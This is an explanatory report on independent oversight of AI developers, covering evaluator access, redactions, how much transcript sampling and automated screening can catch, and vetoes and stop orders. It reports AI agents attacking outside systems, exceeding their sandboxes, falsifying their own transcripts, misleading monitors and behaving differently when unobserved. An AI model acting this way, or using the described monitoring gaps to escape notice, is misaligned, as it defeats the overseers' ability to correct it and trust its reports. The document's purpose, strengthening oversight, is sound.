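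Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mother Jones's parent organisation, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies.

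Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors, but agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September promise. The accord calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have satisfied it.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen because they matter most for judging key safety claims.

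OpenAI is right that standards are missing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) made the same point in September about both access and reporting. But Anthropic then gave METR wider access without waiting for standards, so the lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower. The critics have the better case on access to people and messages. A narrow assessment can still produce valuable results, and METR may learn more from studying one large training run closely than from looking briefly at everything.

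### How both arrangements compare with METR's proposals

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published proposals for assessments of this kind. According to Reuters, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. One of the proposals describes how to investigate the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause. Mother Jones reports that, for experiments on unreleased models, the proposal recommends access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

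| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot | METR's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Some internal resources, chosen for each assessment | Ideally that of an employee studying similar questions |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo and Transluce speak to approved staff, and may request others | Private interviews |
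| Limits on access | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | OpenAI may withhold items from Apollo for technical, security or property reasons; no Slack for any assessor | The developer and evaluator disclose them |
| Publication | No approval needed | Apollo publishes two reports; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Timely |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR may criticise them | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect | Open to readers, who learn that they exist |

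Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the proposals, especially on access to systems and freedom to publish. Still, encouraging staff to talk to METR is weaker than guaranteeing they can do so in private. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions is a real protection, and the two companies' terms are fairly similar on that point.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, but it leaves open what an outside evaluator may see or publish.

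Google and Meta have already accepted a more limited form of review. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents inside a developer might act against it. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examine non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control over the rest.

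xAI has given METR access to its models and free use of them for evaluations and research, as METR records. This lets METR measure what a model can do. It does not by itself show METR how xAI oversees the model internally.

The joint pilot gives Google and Meta an obvious next step, because they have already worked with METR on terms that Anthropic later widened. Compared with separate agreements, reviewing several developers at once makes a company stand out if it refuses to disclose something the others have agreed to disclose. It also lets evaluators describe a problem common to all four without exposing one company's secrets.

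### When the evidence is itself a secret

Even a developer that wants honest reviews has reasons to hide some of what evaluators find, because details that show how dangerous a model is can also help a rival copy it or an attacker misuse it.

| Detail | What it shows about risk | Why a developer would hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | Whether the model can reason at length without writing it out where monitors can read it | Rivals could copy the design |
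| Training data and rewards | Whether training encouraged the model to cheat or deceive | Rivals could copy the method |
| Computing power used | How quickly the next model may improve | Rivals could infer costs and plans |
| Gaps in monitoring | Which misbehaviour would go unnoticed | Intruders, or the agents themselves, could use them |
| Successful biological tests | How much help the model gives towards a weapon | Readers could repeat the steps |

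Architecture is the hardest case. Apollo will test four claims at OpenAI, the last of which is that monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. A new design that let a model carry most of its reasoning forward as numbers nobody can read would badly weaken that claim. The public would have good reason to know about the design, but it could also be the company's most valuable secret.

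The public usually needs the conclusion more than the detail. Readers can understand that a monitoring system misses a certain class of attack without instructions for carrying one out. But if the evidence is withheld, they have to trust the evaluator, and other scientists cannot check the conclusion. Because some findings are both embarrassing and sensitive, developers can also present a merely embarrassing one as sensitive. A rule like the one in Apollo's terms, against redactions made "simply because a finding is unfavorable", is hard to enforce when the company can usually give another reason.

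### Narrow categories, a cleared audience and a referee

Defining narrow categories of redactable information in advance works well for customer data, which is easy to recognise and which a report on a model's dangers rarely needs. Security weaknesses also suit a fixed category if the redaction expires. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An access agreement could set a similar limit and extend it if the developer can show that a fix needs longer.

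Architecture is hard to categorise because some facts about it are essential but most are not. The contract could require the developer to propose a substitute for anything it removes from the report. Similarly, a judge in an American court may let the government replace a classified document with a summary if the defendant can still make an adequate defence. For example, the report could disclose that the model reasons in a form people cannot read, without saying how.

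Evaluators should also state how redactions affect their findings. In its report on the four companies, METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement places little burden on a developer and lets readers distinguish a report with trivial redactions from one that is missing important material.

#### A full report for fewer readers

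The evaluators could write a full report for a small audience with security clearance and a shorter one for the public. METR and Redwood did something like this at OpenAI, but the full report went to the company under review. The method would do more for oversight if the full report also went to someone outside management who could act on it, such as a board's safety committee, a regulator or a government testing institute.

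Banking shows the weakness of disclosing findings only to a cleared audience. According to UA.News, Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, so when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, depositors knew about none of the 31 unresolved findings supervisors had against it. Those who knew had not acted forcefully enough, and nobody else knew enough to press them. A cleared audience should therefore have to record its response to each serious finding, and the public version should at least give the number of findings still open.

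Each additional person who reads confidential material could also leak it. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to the account it uses to access public models, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either incident.

METR's precautions reduce the danger. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, background checks on new staff and training in which colleagues practise deflecting sensitive questions. Only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see what the model writes. A small regulator or board committee might struggle to match these precautions, but it could instead read the full report at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines.

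#### A neutral referee

An outsider can judge whether redactions are justified without publishing the redacted text. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with a draft of the company's internal review. METR interviewed key employees and judged the redactions in the public version justified on balance. For the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text. Both times, METR was checking cuts to Anthropic's own document. If a dispute is over cuts to METR's report, METR is a party to it, so someone else should decide.

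The US government has a body of this kind for classified documents, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. It hears appeals from people whose declassification requests an agency has refused, and it has released additional material in most of the documents it has considered. That record suggests that organisations left to themselves hide more than they need to, although it covers only cases that people chose to appeal. The panel also often takes years, which would be too slow for a report on a model that the developer may soon replace.

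A referee for AI evaluations could work faster by using final-offer arbitration, a method from pay disputes. The developer and the evaluator each submit one version of the disputed passage, and the referee must choose one unchanged. Each side has a reason to be moderate, because an extreme version will probably lose. If the developer wants to delete a whole paragraph about architecture and the evaluator wants to print the technical design, either could win by offering a general sentence that describes the risk but leaves out the design.

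The timetable could be short:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the draft to the developer |
| 14 | The developer's redaction requests are due, each with a reason and a substitute |
| 17 | The evaluator accepts each request or disputes it |
| 21 | Both sides send the referee their final versions |
| 28 | The referee decides, and the evaluator publishes |

If the referee misses the final deadline, the evaluator would publish without the disputed text and mark the omission. The parties should choose the referee before any dispute arises and share the fee equally. One option would be a retired judge with a technical adviser. The referee should not be a current employee of a rival developer, who would understand the material better but should not see it.

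A referee who rules only on redactions cannot help with information that the evaluators have never seen, such as the architecture if the agreement excludes it from the start. The referee should therefore also rule on refusals of access, and the developer should have to show the referee, in private, what it is withholding and why.

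## How much monitoring is enough

Even a monitor with wide access can read only a small part of what a developer's systems produce. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The plan was for them to work at OpenAI for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they worked there for six days in all.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) started with about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning and finished with about 1,300. METR also received 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens each, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read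 them all.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Most of the agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, saying afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

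The team also lacked the time to use much of the analysis from three of its twelve automated searches for particular kinds of behaviour, including the search for attempts to evade security checks.

The researchers found a good way to test whether they had the right records. On the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts, they drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for known signs of the intrusion, which is reasonable but favours activity people already know about.

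OpenAI then supplied the larger set, and the researchers traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in it. METR concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. With one failure in a sample of 100, the true figure could still be slightly below 95%, but it is certainly an improvement on 30%.

The investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication and covered about one week of intense activity. It answered seven agreed questions. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation that also covered the behaviour's causes could take weeks or months.

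### What a random sample can find

A hundred messages were enough to show that most of the evidence was missing, because the gap was large. Rare events are much harder to find by sampling. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, which made up three incidents, the models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts outside the 141,006.

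Suppose an outside monitor had read a random sample of those runs. If *N* is the number of transcripts, *k* the number that contain an incident and *n* the size of the sample, the chance of drawing at least one of the *k* is approximately

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

With a sample of 1,000, each transcript has a 0.71% chance of selection and a 99.29% chance of being left out. The chance of leaving out all three of three bad transcripts is 0.9929 multiplied by itself three times, or 97.9%. That leaves a 2.1% chance of finding any. To find the sample needed for a 95% chance, set the formula equal to 0.95 and solve for *n*:

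*n* = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))

| Transcripts that contain an incident | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 1,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (one for each incident) | 2.1% | 89,000 |
| 4 (if the fourth incident had been among them) | 2.8% | 74,000 |
| 6 (the actual number of runs) | 4.2% | 55,000 |

At half an hour per transcript, 55,000 transcripts would take one person nearly 14 working years. Half an hour is optimistic, since the runs that caused the incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A 95% chance of drawing all six of those runs, rather than just one, requires a sample of nearly 140,000 transcripts, which is almost all of them.

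Finding no incidents in a sample is weak evidence that there are none. If 1,000 random transcripts contain no incident, a monitor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. A set of 141,006 runs could still contain more than 400 incidents.

Random samples work well for finding common faults. If 5% of a developer's safety tests have incomplete records, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A small team can therefore learn a lot from a sample about whether a company follows its own procedures, but very little about whether something rare and serious has happened.

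### Searching everything with AI

Anthropic had AI agents search the runs for signs of trouble instead of sampling them, and identified all three incidents within a day of starting. A targeted search works better than a random one because it concentrates on transcripts where an incident is possible.

The weakness is in choosing which transcripts to search. Anthropic later explained that its search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident among them. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others as serious.

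Suppose a screening tool catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags one good transcript in a thousand. On the original 141,006 runs, it would probably find five of the six bad ones and raise about 141 false alarms, which a few people could read in a couple of weeks. On 481 million transcripts, it would raise about 481,000. At that scale, a developer needs to add a second automated stage and have people read only the transcripts that both stages flag.

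Screening also fails in ways that reading by people might not:

- A model's written reasoning can mislead the model that checks it. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the three original incidents. They would have missed the one involving its Mythos 5 model, because Mythos 5 had argued at length that it was in a simulation and the monitor believed it.
- The tool finds only what somebody thought to look for. A scan for web addresses would not notice an agent that quietly weakened a safety test on an isolated machine.
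- The records may be false. In the OpenAI case, agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts in at least 96 cases. The examples found were small experiments, but an earlier search for deception had overlooked them all.

An overseer can measure the first two problems by planting test cases. It could write 100 transcripts of bad behaviour, some unlike any known incident, and mix them in with real ones. If the screen caught 90, the true detection rate for cases of that kind would probably be between 82% and 95%. The developer should not know in advance what the planted cases contain, or its engineers could tune the screen to them.

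Finding an incident quickly also doesn't guarantee understanding it. In July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have relied so much on the models' stated beliefs. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents for at least eight weeks, which is a more realistic period than six days.

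### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. The table compares these inspectors with the permanent examiners at the largest American banks.

| | Nuclear plants | Largest US banks |
|---|---|---|
| People on site | Usually at least two per plant | About 110 from two agencies at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 |
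| Rotation | Normally after seven years at most | About every five years for the lead examiner |
| What they may do themselves | Go anywhere in the plant, read records, question staff and report | Read records, question staff and demand corrections |
| What their agency may do | Fine the owner, order a shutdown or withdraw the licence | Fine the bank, restrict its business or remove managers |

Two inspectors can cover a nuclear plant because its design changes slowly, detailed rules govern how it runs, and specialists from regional offices visit for particular inspections. An AI developer is more like a bank, with many units doing different things and new products every year.

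METR has six people at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in a comment published by Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell's company sells security services and he gave no figures, but the comparison with banks supports his point about staff numbers. A team that size can still answer a few well-chosen questions.

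However, more staff would not have solved the problem in some of the best-known failures. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan's chief investment office lost more than $6 billion. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had identified risks in that office years earlier and planned to examine it. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that they never did, partly because priorities changed and experienced staff moved to other work. Rotating examiners guards against capture, but the team can lose what the departing examiners knew. A departing examiner should leave a list of unfinished enquiries that somebody else has to close.

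In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to contain the coolant. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about acid deposits and clogged filters but had not recognised what they meant. The commission had also prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, then let it run until February 2002. Its inspector general concluded that the commission had made that decision largely to spare the owner expense.

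Switzerland's regulator had a similar difficulty with Credit Suisse. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the regulator raised concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The monitors in these cases failed for different reasons. The Ohio inspectors could not explain what they saw, a problem that calls for more expertise and a habit of pursuing oddities. The New York examiners knew where to look but did not look there, which is the kind of failure that hiring more monitors helps most. The commission and the Swiss regulator were concerned enough to act but held back. An AI monitor could fail in any of these ways, as OpenAI's own engineers did with the odd traffic of May 2026.

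### When AI agents do the research

People can hope to read the notes and messages that human researchers leave, but AI agents produce far more. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives figures that Anthropic released in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform, or 5,000 for each member of METR's team. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

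Anthropic checks this work in two ways. An online monitor examines every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. Another system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people review about 50 of the most serious.

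Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people look at about one in every one to two million. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely attempt anything harmful, or that the monitor misses many of their attempts.

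An outside team could reread the 50 serious cases that reach people each week and a random sample of 200 flagged cases that don't. If 1% of the unreviewed cases deserved human attention, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one. At four hours for each serious case and half an hour for each sampled one, the work would take 300 hours a week, or between seven and eight full-time people. They would have no time left to test models, interview staff or look at transcripts that no system had flagged.

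Computing power can replace some of this labour. Anthropic said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development during one week in July, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Mint describes this as safety work in general, while Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes it as safety monitoring. An overseer would need to know which it was before judging whether monitoring had enough computing power.

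Interviews become less useful too, because an AI agent's account of its own reasons is less reliable than a researcher's. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told no outside observer would see its replies. For each important result, a monitor should therefore ask for a named person who can explain what the agents did and how the result was checked. If nobody can, someone should check the result again before a release depends on it.

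### Time to build and time to check

If AI speeds up development more than it speeds up checking, outsiders may learn about each model's dangers only after its successor exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two durations for every new generation of model:

- **Time to build** runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release.
- **Time to check** is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review defined in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

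They do not treat any particular ratio of review time to training time as safe. An adequate review may reasonably take longer than training, and a review that finishes on time can still be wrong. They are mainly concerned about what they call review debt, which builds up when a developer starts on the next model before anyone has properly assessed serious questions about the last one. They therefore want each developer to publish a rule for what it must complete before the next major step. A developer could publish this rule, along with its training and review times, without anyone else's agreement.

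Both figures are easy to distort once they matter.

| Figure | How a developer could distort it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | Start the clock late or stop it early | Record each stage, from the first training run to release |
| Time to check | Define the review so narrowly that difficult questions fall outside it | An independent body defines a complete review beforehand |
| Time to check | Declare the review complete although the team did not understand the model | Publish open questions and disagreements beside the figure |

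Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to record both building time and review time, hold the raw logs and publish any change in the counting rules. Until there is such a supervisor, the developer would keep these records itself and disclose that it does. The researchers worry about a recorded building time that is too short, but a developer might also want to lengthen it, because including months of early experiments would make a slow review look proportionate. The supervisor should check whether building time is overstated as well as understated.

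The durations would also help an overseer decide whether to hire more reviewers. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and one team needs six months to review each. After two years the developer has finished six models and the team has reviewed three. A second team would clear the backlog, but every review would still end two months after the next model was ready. To close that gap, reviewers would have to start during training, or divide each review among more people, or the developer would have to wait.

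## Vetoes and orders to stop

A review that takes longer than the developer's own timetable has little effect unless somebody can make the developer wait, using a veto or a stop order. A veto could cover five kinds of decision.

| Decision | Example | What it concerns | Result of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a hazardous research project | Training a model to deceive testers, to see whether they notice | Safety research itself | The project waits or changes |
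| Cancelling a safety project | Closing a study that has produced unwelcome results | Safety research itself | The project continues |
| Starting a large training run | Building the next flagship model | The findings of safety research | The chips do other work |
| Using a model internally | Letting agents write the company's code | The findings | Only the testing team uses it |
| Releasing a model | Selling access to customers | The findings | Customers keep the old model |

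Safety research can endanger outsiders, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. Testers often remove a model's safeguards because the safeguards hide what it can do. An overseer with a veto over such projects would mainly check whether the test environment could contain the model.

A veto over cancelling a safety project is unusual because it makes a developer keep spending money. It should therefore expire, perhaps after six months or once the team has written up its results. Otherwise the developer would have to keep funding projects that had failed.

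To veto training, internal use or release, the overseer needs the results of the research but no authority over how the researchers work. A release veto comes late, since staff may have used the model for months by then. A veto over internal use comes earlier and could be part of existing checks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models. The company could require an outsider to sign off at that point.

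### American research ethics boards

American law already gives committees a veto over research on people. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, two years after the press revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for decades. Universities and hospitals that receive federal money for such research must get an institutional review board to approve each study, unless the study is exempt. Similar rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them.

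A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. Several rules make its veto strong:

- The institution's officials may refuse a study that the board approved, but they may not approve one that the board refused.
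- One experienced member can approve some low-risk studies alone. Only the full board can refuse a study.
- A board that refuses must give written reasons and let the researcher reply. Federal rules do not create a higher board to hear appeals.
- The board may suspend or end approved research if researchers break its conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. It must promptly report its reasons to the researcher, the institution and the federal department concerned.

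The US government can enforce its rules for research on people by stopping that research across a whole institution. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study that a review board at Johns Hopkins University had approved. Federal officials then suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people for several days.

An AI overseer could copy most of this, with the important exception of the federal rule against boards considering the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. The boards exist to protect participants, whereas a dangerous model mostly threatens people who took no part in the research.

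#### Delays and inconsistent decisions

In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for one observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process, and the median wait was 286 days, which could be long enough for a developer to release the successor to an AI model.

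Much of the work came from applying separately at each site. Since 2020, federal rules have required a single board for most studies that span several American institutions. This prevents contradictory decisions, but it also means no second board can catch what the first one missed.

Boards can also be too lenient. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had invented a company and a surgical gel, then submitted a fake trial to three commercial boards. Two refused it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it. A developer should therefore not be able to choose among competing overseers for each decision.

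Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the research on American boards in 2011 and found plenty of evidence of inconsistency, but no study that had measured how well boards protect participants. The boards are good evidence that institutions can operate under a binding veto, but much weaker evidence that the veto prevents harm.

### A procedure for refusing and stopping

An AI contract would need one procedure for proposals, which can usually wait a month, and a faster one for stopping a runaway agent. The periods below are suggestions.

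| Step | Veto over a proposal | Order to stop current work |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer proposes a decision on an agreed list | An incident, a worrying test result or a warning from staff |
| Evidence | The developer shows that the risk is acceptable | The overseer has reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm |
| Who decides | A panel of three, by majority | One duty officer, then the panel |
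| Time limit | 30 days, with one extension of 15 | 72 hours, which the panel can extend by 14 days at a time |
| Silence | Depends on the decision | The order lapses |
| Appeal | A separate panel rules within 14 days | A separate panel rules within seven days |
| Public record | The decision, the reasons in summary and any override | The same, plus how long the stop lasted |

#### Triggers and evidence

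A vague trigger leads to arguments about whether the overseer has any say. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government might run a project to build very powerful AI. She proposes three triggers for reporting: a fixed interval, a set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and the appearance of a listed ability. She would set these well below the level at which work must stop, so that leaders are warned in advance.

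At the time, she notes, OpenAI's framework called for new tests after effective compute doubled, Anthropic's after it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's after sixfold. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, a *k*-fold trigger is reached after

ln *k* / ln *g* years

At threefold annual growth, the three triggers come after about 8, 15 and 20 months. Unlike fixed dates, they come sooner if progress speeds up.

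Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which set in advance how far prices must fall before trading halts. American exchanges pause for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and close for the day when it falls 20%. No single number measures an AI model's danger as well as an index measures a market fall, so a trigger should usually start a review and leave the decision to people.

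The developer should have to prove its case for a new proposal because it has the evidence and wants the change. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly wants an affirmative safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, before a project moves to its next stage. The overseer should need little evidence to issue a stop order and more for each extension. Otherwise, the overseer would either have to wait for proof during an emergency or be able to halt work for months on a suspicion.

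#### Silence and appeals

If the overseer does not respond by the deadline to a proposal for a hazardous project, a large training run or a release, the proposal should be treated as refused, because the harm may be impossible to reverse. A model awaiting internal use should stay with the testing team until the overseer answers. If a developer proposes to cancel a safety project, the overseer's silence can count as consent. An overseer with too few staff could block a developer by never answering, so after the deadline the developer should be able to take the proposal straight to the appeal panel.

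Appeals should go to a panel whose members did not make the original decision and do not work for the developer. An appeal to the chief executive would let management overrule the veto. The disputed work should stay stopped during the appeal, so the panel needs a short deadline.

#### Emergencies

Emergency powers work only if the overseer hears about the emergency. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a US government system for urgent intelligence warnings. In that system's first year, the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

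She would also let technical staff start an emergency pause. Toyota does something similar on its assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to report a fault and, if necessary, stop the line. Staff at an AI developer would need the same protection from punishment, even for false alarms.

A short stop need not ruin a training run. Developers regularly save checkpoints, so they can usually resume from the last one. They lose the work done since that checkpoint, and the chips sit idle during the stop unless developers can use them for something else.

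#### Recording overrides

Some contracts might let the developer's board override the overseer in exceptional cases. This would make the power weaker than a true veto, but the board would face public scrutiny if it had to publish the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to name whoever overrode a warning and give the reason. The names of staff who raised the concern would stay confidential. The public version could also omit secret details, as long as it disclosed that the decision existed.

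### The supervisor proposed in October 2026

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators lack three things that make bank supervisors effective. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement, both sides know in advance how a dispute will escalate, and the supervisor can eventually act. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose an independent team inside each developer, with employee-level access and funding from a pool that all participating developers pay into.

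The team would raise a concern with a named senior person at the developer, then with the board, and then with an independent outside body. Each step would have a time limit. At the top of this ladder, a person who does not report to the chief executive, and whom the developer cannot dismiss, could stop three things:

- the start of a training run above a set amount of computing power
- the release of a model above a set level of capability
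- the operation of autonomous agents outside a sandbox, a test environment cut off from other systems.

This list does not cover starting hazardous research or cancelling safety projects. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the July attack to justify the power over agents, but nobody at OpenAI had decided to let those agents out. To prevent a similar attack, the supervisor would also need the power to block a test until somebody had checked its sandbox.

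The outside body is also poorly suited to the job the proposal gives it. It would be the last step before a stop order, and only it could extend an emergency stop. But the paper outlines a body of five to seven members who would judge what developers publish about their governance, with updates every six months, and would not inspect models or certify safety. It could not decide within days whether a training run was dangerous unless it had technical staff or a separate panel of experts.

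Rosenbacke and colleagues leave many details to a later contract, including the evidence needed for a stop, how long it lasts and how appeals work. They also want the supervisor to record its decisions not to intervene, which would show whether it had seen a danger and not acted on it. They disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### How OpenAI's committee has used its power

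OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has authority over releases, under the company's 2025 agreements with two state attorneys general. Its chair, Zico Kolter, described that authority cautiously, telling the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

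GPT-6 Astra was the committee's most visible test. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. That threshold had been theoretical until then, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It restarted its large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

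The committee had at least one serious matter to consider. OpenAI disclosed in its safety overview that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than the previous model and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. It also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to release the model on that evidence, but OpenAI did not mention the committee's decision in its announcement or safety overview. Paul Christiano was appointed to the committee only after the release, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported the appointment on 9 September.

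Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes the decision as OpenAI's own.

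No public account of these decisions documents a refusal by the committee. Outsiders cannot tell whether it objected privately and persuaded management or approved everything. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of the releases the committee reviewed, changed, delayed and refused, without naming the models or disclosing technical secrets.

### When a veto is worth its mistakes

A count of refusals would still not show whether they were correct. If an overseer reviewed 1,000 decisions, 20 of them dangerous, it might refuse 80% of the dangerous ones (16) and 5% of the 980 harmless ones (49). Only 16 of its 65 refusals, about a quarter, would be correct, even though it judged most decisions correctly. Because most decisions are harmless, even a low error rate produces many wrongful refusals.

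Let *D* be the cost of a dangerous decision that goes ahead and *W* the cost of a wrongful stop. Leaving aside the overseer's own expenses, the veto pays if

16*D* > 49*W*

or if a dangerous decision costs more than about 3.1 times as much as a wrongful stop. The result depends heavily on how common danger is. If only five of the 1,000 decisions were dangerous, the same overseer would make four right stops and about 50 wrongful ones, and the ratio would have to exceed 12.

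Now suppose an appeal panel reviews all 65 stops. It lifts 35 of the 49 wrongful ones, but also two of the 16 justified ones.

| | Without appeal | With appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Right stops that remain | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful stops that remain | 49 | 14 |
| Share of remaining stops that are right | 25% | 50% |
| Dangerous decisions that go ahead | 4 | 6 |
| The veto pays if *D* is more than | 3.1*W* | 1.0*W* |

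The appeal makes the veto worthwhile at a much lower level of danger. But a successful appeal still takes time. If each of the 35 lifted stops does a quarter as much harm as a full wrongful stop, the last figure rises to about 1.6*W*.

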